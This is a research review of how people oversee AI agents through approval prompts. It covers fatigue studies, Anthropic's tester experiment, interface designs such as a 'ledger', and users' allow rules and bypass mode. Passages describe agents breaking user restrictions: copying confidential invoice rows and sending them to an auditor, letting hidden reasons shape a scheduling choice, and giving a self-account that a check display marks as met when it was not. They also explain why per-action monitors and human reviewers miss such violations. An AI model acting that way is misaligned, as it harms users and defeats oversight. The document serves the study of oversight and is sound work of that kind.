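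*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer with limited attention and finds that safety peaks when the agent refers only some of its actions to a person, so asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) runs a simulation assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best policy changed with the assumed strength of this fatigue, so the simulation supports only the conclusion that fewer prompts help if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. Neither result comes from observing people.

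### Choosing when to ask

The timing of prompts might be a better guide than their number. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat timing as a problem of minimising the user's time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, searched step by step for the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

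The model assigns a time cost to each of these activities. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent will next ask at step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + q · M(j) + Σ fₘ · (Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + M(m − 1))

C is the time the user needs to confirm step j. The probability q that every step since i is correct is the product of the agent's success rates on those steps. M(j) is the minimum expected time from step j to the end, assuming the best choice of later checks. The sum covers each step m, from i + 1 to j, at which the first error could have happened, and fₘ is the probability that it happened there. If it did, the user spends Dₘ looking for the error and Kₘ explaining the correction, the agent spends Rₘ redoing steps m to j, and the task resumes from step m − 1.

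A program can work out where to place the checks by starting at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and working backwards. It can ignore Kₘ because someone has to explain each correction no matter when the error is found, so the placement of the checks doesn't change that work.

In a hypothetical two-step task, confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a single check at the end takes about 1.9 units on average, while checking after each step takes 2.7. At a 60% success rate, checking after each step is slightly faster, at 6.0 units against 6.1. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated 16-step task. At success rates of 70% or below, the model scheduled a check after nearly every step, and at 99% it scheduled only one, at the end.

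The model rests on four stated assumptions:

- The task has a clear difference between correct and incorrect results.
- The user doesn't know the task well, and so has to review from the beginning.
- An early error spoils later steps until someone corrects it.
- Once the user has verified a step, all earlier steps count as correct.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. They saved about 29% when the error came early and almost nothing when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

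The timed comparisons used tasks with a planted error. Based on the model's success rates, about a third of such tasks would normally finish without an error, and extra checks would only slow those down. The study also compared the schedule with only one alternative, a check at the end. It tested checks at every step or at random points only in simulations.

The result is useful for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't transfer well to approving risky actions. The fourth assumption fails in the invoice task. A user who looked at the final request and found the tool, recipient and file name correct would "verify" it, and the model would then mark the copying of raw rows as correct too. The model also doesn't allow for a user who inspects a faulty step and misses the fault, as participants did in five of 40 trials in the preliminary study.

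The model considers only time, so it treats an error as the time needed to redo the work. That suits a shopping cart, but not a confidential file sent to an auditor, which the agent can't recall. The success rates are also averages over ordinary work, so they don't reveal when hostile text starts to steer a normally reliable agent. Zhou and colleagues leave safety to future work and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

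### Could a careful reviewer remember?

Someone might object that the prompt needn't show the history, because a careful person can remember it. A user who set the "totals only" restriction ten minutes ago, and then approved a request that plainly described copying raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, could reasonably be expected to connect the two when that file name came up again.

Some of the formal results leave out what the reviewer already knows. Pandey and colleagues classify a human who approves individual tool calls as seeing only the current action and detecting none of their eight kinds of failure. That classification describes only what the prompt supplies. A reviewer who is also the user knows what they asked for, and could refuse an email to a stranger without any help from the software.

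However, reviewers can only remember what they have seen. In the invoice task, the agent reads the vendor's note without asking. If an allow rule covers file edits, the agent also copies the rows without asking, and the first prompt the reviewer sees is the request to send.

An approval prompt may also have shown the user too little at the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One such command was `python3 setup.py`. Its effects, like those of `npm test`, depend on a script that the command doesn't show, so a reviewer could remember the command exactly and still not know which files it had changed.

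The objection holds best for a short task with one reviewer who wrote the restriction and saw each relevant step described by its effect. It gets weaker as sessions get longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes sessions that last for hours or run in parallel, where reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck. Someone who supervises several agents, or takes over from a colleague halfway through, would have to remember events they barely noticed or never saw. Brewer and Nash had the computer keep track of even a simple list of opened files, rather than rely on the analyst's memory.

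Even people who remember the facts may not connect them. In the user study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the full history on the screen still approved about a third of the forbidden requests.

Even a reviewer who remembered and connected everything in a run would miss some violations. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but may not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so either offer is acceptable on its own. The assistant broke the rule by letting the hidden reason affect its choice, which a reviewer could detect only by comparing the two runs.

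Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect violations of this kind, because each run complies on its own and flagging either would be a false alarm. Nine language models each judged ten versions of the example three times, one action at a time. Eight blocked nothing, and the ninth blocked three of 30 cases, close to its rate on harmless runs. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine flagged all 30 cases and the other flagged 17. These tests don't measure how often agents actually leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not do so in 80 trials of the scheduling task.

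## Experiments on reviewers who see many prompts

Calculations about approval chains depend on how often people refuse a prompt, and researchers can learn this only by observing people. Researchers had studied consent dialogs, phone permissions and browser warnings for years before AI agents started asking for approval.

### Dialogs before AI agents

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Fewer people agreed when the dialog asked politely or when the button text presented agreement as voluntary. The more the dialog looked like a software licence, the more blindly people accepted it. To tell considered answers from automatic ones, Böhme and Köpsell looked at how long people took and whether they opened the online help.

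Their explanation is that compulsory licence screens had trained people to click through anything similar. This is an inference, because the experiment varied the dialog's appearance rather than the number of dialogs each person had already seen. If it is right, people can be habituated to a program's first prompt by prompts from other programs.

In 2011 Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users for *Android Permissions* (2012), and 17.5% said they had looked at the list the last time they installed an app. They also watched people install apps on their own phones. Of the 24 people they counted, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but skipped it, and ten didn't know it existed.

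Three of the ten who skipped the list said they used to look at it and had stopped. This is consistent with fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed permission warnings. One woman had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it. But fatigue can't explain the ten people who had never noticed the list. Even people who read the list might not have understood it, since only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

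Results like these supported a common belief that people ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this belief on 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in ordinary use. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the website.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
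| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, so the belief was wrong. Both browsers in the last row were warning about the same problem, so the difference between them shows how much can depend on design. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Firefox also saved a user's exception for a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit.

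Some of the gap had other causes. Chrome didn't let users past the warning on certain important sites, which Akhawe and Felt estimated could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Remembered exceptions also distort the comparison. Suppose someone leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Their click-through rate is 50% in Firefox, which remembers the exception after the first visit, and 90% in Chrome, which repeats the warning each time, for the same behavior. A "don't ask again" button can distort an AI agent's approval rate in the same way.

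Requiring more clicks did little to stop people from dismissing warnings. Chrome's users dismissed its malware warning more often than Firefox's users dismissed theirs, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as many times as they have to.

Users did show signs of fatigue. Chrome's most common identity error made up 56% of its identity warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of these. Another 17.6% of the warnings were for an expired certificate. A certificate is the electronic document that vouches for a site. Users clicked through 57.4% of the expired-certificate warnings, and they dismissed the common error faster. However, the two errors mean different things, and an expired certificate on a familiar site may be more surprising. The difference is also evidence that some users read the warnings,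 because Chrome gave the reason in the main text. In Firefox, which put the reason in a secondary dialog, the type of error made little difference to what users did.

### Sign-in approval floods

Bryan and colleagues cite attacks that flood a person with sign-in requests as a forerunner of consent fatigue in AI agents. After its breach in September 2022, Uber said that a contractor had received repeated requests to approve a sign-in and eventually accepted one.

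The industry's main response was number matching, which Microsoft began requiring for approvals in its Authenticator app in 2023. The sign-in screen shows a number, and the person must type it into the phone. Someone who isn't signing in has no number to type, so an attacker's sign-in now usually fails even though people are no more attentive than before.

This remedy doesn't transfer easily to AI agents. A user who approves a dangerous command started the session themselves, and could copy a number from the screen without reading the command beside it.

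Limiting the number of requests seems more transferable. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?*, floods of approval requests always succeeded without a limit and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with one. Under the same limits, floods succeeded slightly more often, 65% to 70% of the time, against a design that made the user relay a one-time code, because the code added another prompt. The approvers were programs, so the exact rates are weak evidence about people.

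### Anthropic's 1,053 testers

Anthropic claimed in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, it published an experiment that measured this effect.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

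The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
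| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. Having a person check everything the reviewer allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming people behaved as they did here. People might do better if the software showed them only a few doubtful cases, but this study didn't test that.

The sample of 1,053 testers is large enough that random variation alone would only move the human catch rate between roughly 11.5% and 15.7%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few people reliably notice danger or everyone notices it occasionally. As calculated earlier, this greatly affects how often a series of prompts would stop a harmful chain.

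The study also covers only dangers that a person could see in the prompt itself. It therefore measures inattention, and perhaps failure to recognise a dangerous command, but not cumulative violations such as the invoice file, where the prompt omits the evidence a reviewer would need to spot the problem.

### Was it fatigue?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

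Consent fatigue would produce this decline, but so could a change in who was answering. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random, or how many testers reached 50 prompts. Those who did may have been the fastest clickers. Suppose, for illustration, that half the testers are careful and refuse 30% of dangerous commands, the other half are hurried and refuse 5%, and nobody's attention changes. Early prompts would reach both groups, for a catch rate of 17.5%. If only hurried testers got past 50 prompts, the late catch rate would be 5%, which would reproduce the whole decline without any fatigue.

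Testers may also have learned to expect harmless prompts. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the 51st to be harmless too. For a person who starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones, which is 14% after five prompts and 2% after 50. A break might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it would not change this expectation.

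People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) analyses two experiments in which people had to spot images of blast cells, which are immature blood cells. In one, 39 students saw blocks in which 75%, 50% or 25% of the images showed the target. The other included blocks at 90% and 10%. The effect could persist even when the analysis pooled many people's answers, so adding a second approver might not fix it. Dangerous agent actions are presumably much rarer than one in ten, though nobody seems to have measured how strongly their rarity affects approvals.

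The decline, whatever its cause, accounts for only a small part of the failure. If every tester had matched the early catch rate of 17%, the group would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still approved about 874. Asking for approval less often, with no other change to the product, could bring an improvement of roughly that size.

Much of the inattention was therefore present early on. Anthropic doesn't define "early", so it may still mean after a number of prompts, when some fatigue could already have built up. But Böhme and Köpsell's result suggests that people also bring existing habits to the prompts.

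### How much to trust the 13.6%

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe prompts. If they also refused 13.6% of those, they were no better than chance at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code users do, they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one. Even then, the late catch rate of 5% would be only two percentage points above their refusal rate for safe commands.

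The automated reviewer's 89% also lacks a false-alarm rate, and a program that blocked everything would score 100%. This reviewer clearly doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, have included a block since mid-May 2026. But that figure comes from different work and counts sessions rather than individual commands, so it can't be used as the false-alarm rate.

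The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful, because they had no project of their own to lose. Research on browser warnings suggests that having something to lose matters. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox identity warning on their bank's website. In the exit survey, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In ordinary use, the click-through rate for a similar warning with different wording was 33%. In a laboratory study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those who used their own bank login did.

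In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI tools likewise said they checked an AI's work more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. A tester in a disposable environment has less reason to check than a developer whose company's database is at risk. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

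If the study's setting halved the catch rate, people working on their own projects would refuse about 27% of dangerous commands. Even with an error that large in the study, human approval would still be a weak safeguard.

The comparison is also uneven because the automated reviewer only has to look for dangerous actions, while the testers had coding to do. The setup fairly reflects how companies use approval prompts, but it doesn't show how well people could review if reviewing were their job. Anthropic doesn't report testing a group that was told to look for danger. Such a group would have shown how many dangerous commands people could recognise when they tried, and so how much of the failure was due to inattention.

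Anthropic was also arguing for a product change when it published the study, which appeared in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's Cat Wu had earlier told Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", and had promised to publish evaluations in the following weeks. Anthropic may well have had the results by then, so the timing isn't evidence of anything improper, but the company built the automated reviewer, commissioned the test and chose what to report.

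Anthropic also decided what to test. It designed auto mode to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the "clearly dangerous" commands probably come from those same categories. The reviewer may therefore score below 89% on dangers its designers hadn't considered.

Using clearly dangerous commands does let researchers tell which approvals were mistakes, at least if Anthropic's commands were as clearly dangerous as the company says. Researchers can't always do this with ambiguous actions. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

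The study is good evidence that people approve most dangerous commands when prompts interrupt other work. It is weaker evidence about how quickly they tire, and it doesn't establish what share of dangerous commands a particular company's staff would catch.

### The experiment still missing

To isolate fatigue, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see many or few prompts and measure how many dangerous ones they catch. They would also have to vary how rare the dangerous prompts are, to separate fatigue from people's expectation that a prompt will be safe. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done either with people approving an agent's actions, although several come close.

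Zhou and colleagues varied how often people checked an agent's work but measured time and preference. Hossain and colleagues varied what the prompt displayed and gave everyone the same number of decisions. *Habituation at the Gate* found that code reviewers approved more as they gained experience, but it observed them at work without controlling what they saw.

Yan compared people who wrote permission rules in advance with people who used other permission designs. The rule-writers saw fewer prompts for overreach (actions that went beyond the task) but approved a larger share of them. Users in that group had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions the agent carried out. This counts against the idea that people automatically take more care when they see fewer prompts. It doesn't disprove fatigue, because the rule-writers saw prompts only for kinds of action they had earlier chosen to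 decide case by case. Writing the rules may also have made them feel protected.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) has the right kind of control, but it tested an AI reviewer. The experimenters planted errors in short AI-written financial reports, and could set the error rate and tell the reviewer what it was. They ran 540 separate sessions, and they state that the results are not direct evidence about people.

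Companies that deploy agents could collect some of the missing evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them. It also suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. Planted errors are the most direct measure, since a missed one is a definite failure, whereas a quick approval may come from someone who knows the command well. But they also make errors more common, so reviewers who know about the test may become more careful than usual.

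## Experiments on what the reviewer is shown

Planting errors can reveal whether reviewers are paying attention, but even an attentive reviewer needs a prompt that contains the fact the decision depends on. Hossain and colleagues tested how much a prompt's contents matter by showing people the same kinds of request with different amounts of information.

### The same requests with four different prompts

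Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, were assigned to four interfaces, 20 to each. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 proposals from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, which gave 960 decisions. Six of each volunteer's 12 proposals broke the user's instructions; some were local violations and others were cumulative.

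- The short description stated briefly what the agent wanted to do.
- The exact-arguments prompt added the actual contents of the tool call. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` is roughly of this kind.
- The log added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far, in time order.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the outcome. In the invoice task, a statement above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

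The ledger never labeled an action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the stated outcome with the instructions, which the screen showed word for word.

| Prompt | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
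| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People using the ledger approved 37 fewer of the 120 unsafe proposals than people using the short description, and refused 7 more of the 120 legitimate ones. The ledger therefore made people better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Most of the improvement came from adding information, since the log alone accounts for 27 of the 37.

Decisions also took about twice as long with the ledger as with the short description, and people rated their workload more than 50% higher. At the median times, 60 prompts would take 33 minutes with the ledger and 16 with the short description. Each volunteer saw only 12 prompts, so the study can't show whether people would still read the ledger by the sixtieth.

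### Did organising the facts help?

The comparison between the log and the ledger matters most to a designer who already records everything, because the two differ only in arrangement. People approved 39 unsafe proposals with the log and 29 with the ledger, a difference of half a proposal per person. This result is uncertain because, with 20 people in each group, a few unusually trusting volunteers could produce a gap of that size. The 120 decisions per group are weaker evidence than 120 independent decisions would be, because each person made six of them and a trusting person tends to be trusting every time.

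Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios. They estimated that the unsafe approval rate (the share of forbidden proposals that people approved) was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have helped a great deal, a little or not at all. They describe the analysis as exploratory and don't say whether they assigned people to the interfaces at random.

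The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such proposals with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed when a dependency passes through several files. If an agent copies confidential rows into a spreadsheet, charts them, and puts the chart in a slide deck, a short statement about the deck may omit the link that matters. A log contains every link, but the reader has to connect them.

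The numbers fit this explanation only loosely. If compression were the problem, people using the ledger should have done worse on these proposals than on cumulative violations in general. They did better, approving 23% of these proposals compared with 27.5% of all cumulative violations. The two groups tied because people using the log improved on their overall rate by more, approving 23% compared with 36%. With 30 decisions in each group, this could easily be chance. A diagram of the chain might help, as the study suggests, but it didn't test one.

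People using the ledger also approved seven of 40 local violations, where the breach was in the request itself. So reviewers made plain oversights even with complete information and no other task.

### Half the requests were malicious

People who repeatedly see malicious requests have good reason to look for them. Even with the short description, volunteers refused 45% of the forbidden proposals, whereas Anthropic's testers, who were busy coding and saw mostly harmless prompts, refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two studies used different dangers, so their refusal rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that all four unsafe approval rates would be higher in ordinary work. It is unknown whether the differences between the prompts would remain.

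When violations are rare, most of the additional requests that reviewers block with the ledger may be legitimate. If one request in 100 is forbidden and the study's rates still hold, then over 10,000 requests, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about 31 more of the 100 forbidden requests and block about 578 more of the 9,900 legitimate ones. That may be a good trade for bank transfers, where a phone call can fix a wrongly refused request but a wrong approval loses the money, but it's a poor trade for routine file edits.

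### Four design principles

Hossain and colleagues built the ledger on four principles:

- Restate the user's limits in the user's own words, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
- Show the exact action as trusted software recorded it, since approval also fails if what runs differs from what the person approved.
- State the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps that bear on it.
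- Link each claim to the recorded events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

Showing the exact action is the only one of these principles that the experiment tests separately, and it lowered the unsafe approval rate from 55.0% to 43.3%. The log added the user's limits and the agent's history together, so either could explain the next drop. The ledger also added two things at once, the combined effect and the links. Hossain and colleagues don't report how often anyone opened a link, so there is no evidence yet that people use them.

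The links matter most when the stated effect is wrong. In this study the statements were correct, so a reviewer who believed them without checking would have done well. Hossain and colleagues recognise that a confident but mistaken summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent. They call for an experiment that shows people deliberately wrong summaries.

### When the summary is wrong

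The closest work to that experiment examines how people check an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that operates a web browser. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged the agent's work from a trace, a record of its steps and stated reasons.

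The first study gave people the ordinary trace, with screenshots and a text entry for each action. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct figure.

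The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants saw each format with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a chain of small steps would look reasonable too.

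For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. The display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this display and some with the ordinary trace.

Participants found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Their accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display therefore didn't help them catch more errors, and accuracy rose only because they accepted more of the right answers. Their confidence when they accepted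 a wrong answer rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be the cause. They prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a green tick. But they don't compare true ticks with false ones. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy between the displays.

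The ledger, by contrast, made users' confidence match their accuracy slightly better than the log did. Ledger users' Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result, was 0.143, compared with 0.164 for people using the log (lower is better). One likely reason the ledger and the ticks had different effects is that the ledger's statements were true, while some of the ticks may not have been.

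The ledger would lose its whole advantage over the log once about one in eight forbidden requests had a misleading summary. This estimate takes the unsafe approval rates for both at face value and assumes that people approve 90% of forbidden requests when the summary wrongly makes them look harmless (an invented figure). In a separate test, the monitor behind the ledger missed seven of 120 violations, or about one in 17. That leaves some margin, but an attacker who could cause more misses would use it up.

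This is a reason to be careful about who writes the summary more than a reason to omit it. A reviewer with a bare prompt may already be trusting the agent's own account of the action, which is why Microsoft recommends building summaries from the underlying tool calls. It probably also helps to state the effect and leave the verdict to the reviewer, because people are more likely to stop reading when they see a green tick than when they see "this file came from the raw invoices".

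### Whether people check what they could check

Links to evidence protect only reviewers who follow them and know what to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* examined this with 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the supplied tests but broke a requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

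They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it, so an organisation would have learned very little by asking reviewers whether they were sure.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests, but many did so by rerunning an example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

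Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases. They misread it in five of these, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A prompt that shows "tests passed" therefore needs to include what the tests covered, so that the reviewer can see what was not tested.

People seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, people may miss more problems at approval prompts, which usually follow a long run of successes.

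*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings as another way to make people look closely. Its 303 participants each did three of nine tasks with agents that an attacker had already compromised. One task was to choose a job candidate when one résumé contained hidden text meant to influence the agent's ranking. Participants saw either a notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious.

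Afterwards, 8.6% of people with the notice reported that something was unusual or that they were unsure, compared with 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert, which stopped people at the suspicious output. 2.7% of those with the notice and 17.2% of those with the alert could describe the attack correctly.

The exact figures need some caution because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in their methods but report groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often the warnings would make people suspicious of an honest agent.

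The alert worked much better when the user could check the output easily. It raised the share of users who noticed from 6.3% to 40% with an agent that wrote cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% with one that searched the web. The share reached only 15% for booking travel and answering email, where checking meant comparing many details. This supports the ledger's approach of assembling the evidence for the reviewer, since telling people to be careful doesn't make checking easier.

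People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A "view evidence" link might reassure people in the same way even if they never open it.

The two studies had conflicting results on whether expertise helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. Li and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other users under the notice, 6.8% compared with 9.6%, and call this the "expert's paradox". One way to reconcile the results is that knowing Python helps someone find a bug in Python code but doesn't help them notice that the agent read something hostile an hour earlier.

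### What people see when they watch the agent

One possible remedy for missing history is to show the reviewer everything the agent does, as it does it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, later published at the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users. For example, one site had a box already ticked to share the user's data, and another hid important terms. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

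People avoided more of the manipulation when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They avoided the pre-ticked box 80% of the time when supervising and 33.3% when alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

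They avoided the manipulation without noticing it more often. Participants said they had seen none 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people follow the agent's path and stop looking at the rest of the page. Several participants examined only the product the agent had picked. A prompt about a single pending action narrows attention similarly. The screen also showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 of the 22 participants said they had to guess its reasons.

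Much of the benefit may have come from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator on its own, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a person supervising, those five had the lowest success rates in the study, from 25% to 81.8%, while none of the others fell below 90%.

Operator was also the most careful of the six agents tested, so supervision probably works less well with other agents than these results suggest. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* tested leading agents on 700 web tasks and found that manipulative designs steered them in more than 70%, compared with an average of 31% for people. A person who follows the lead of an agent like that will more often end up with a result they didn't want.

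## How people use approval prompts in deployed agents

The people in these experiments had to answer whatever prompts the researchers gave them. People using an agent for their own work can also decide how often it asks for approval, and Anthropic's records of Claude Code show that many users want it to ask less often.

### Approvals, allow rules and bypass mode

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in its description of how it built auto mode, and 97% in figures it published in August 2026. The later figures also cover plans and the settings people had chosen by June.

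| What Anthropic counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 97% | Permission prompts |
| Rejections | 39% | Plans presented for approval |
| Users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

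These percentages have different bases. The 62% counts developers, including both those who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` and those who never see a prompt. The 25% counts sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. It excludes sessions that switch to bypass mode later and includes any that run in an isolated environment, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable.

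How broad the allow rules are is more worrying than how many there are. Anthropic found that 5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs code. A rule that permits `python` with any arguments permits any Python program, which can delete files or start other commands. Anthropic calls these rules "essentially equivalent" to allowing everything.

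It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has one that is effectively unlimited. If they cover only users with a rule, about 24% of active users have an effectively unlimited one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic attributes this to convenience, but some users may not realise how much they have allowed. The prompt can also encourage a broad rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a Codex prompt from a task that changed one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Codex applies such a rule to any command that begins the same way, so this one would also cover edits to many other files.

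The 97% figure covers only the prompts that still appear, and people who have turned prompts off contribute hardly any of those. The share of an agent's actions that a person considers must therefore be much smaller than the prompt figures imply.

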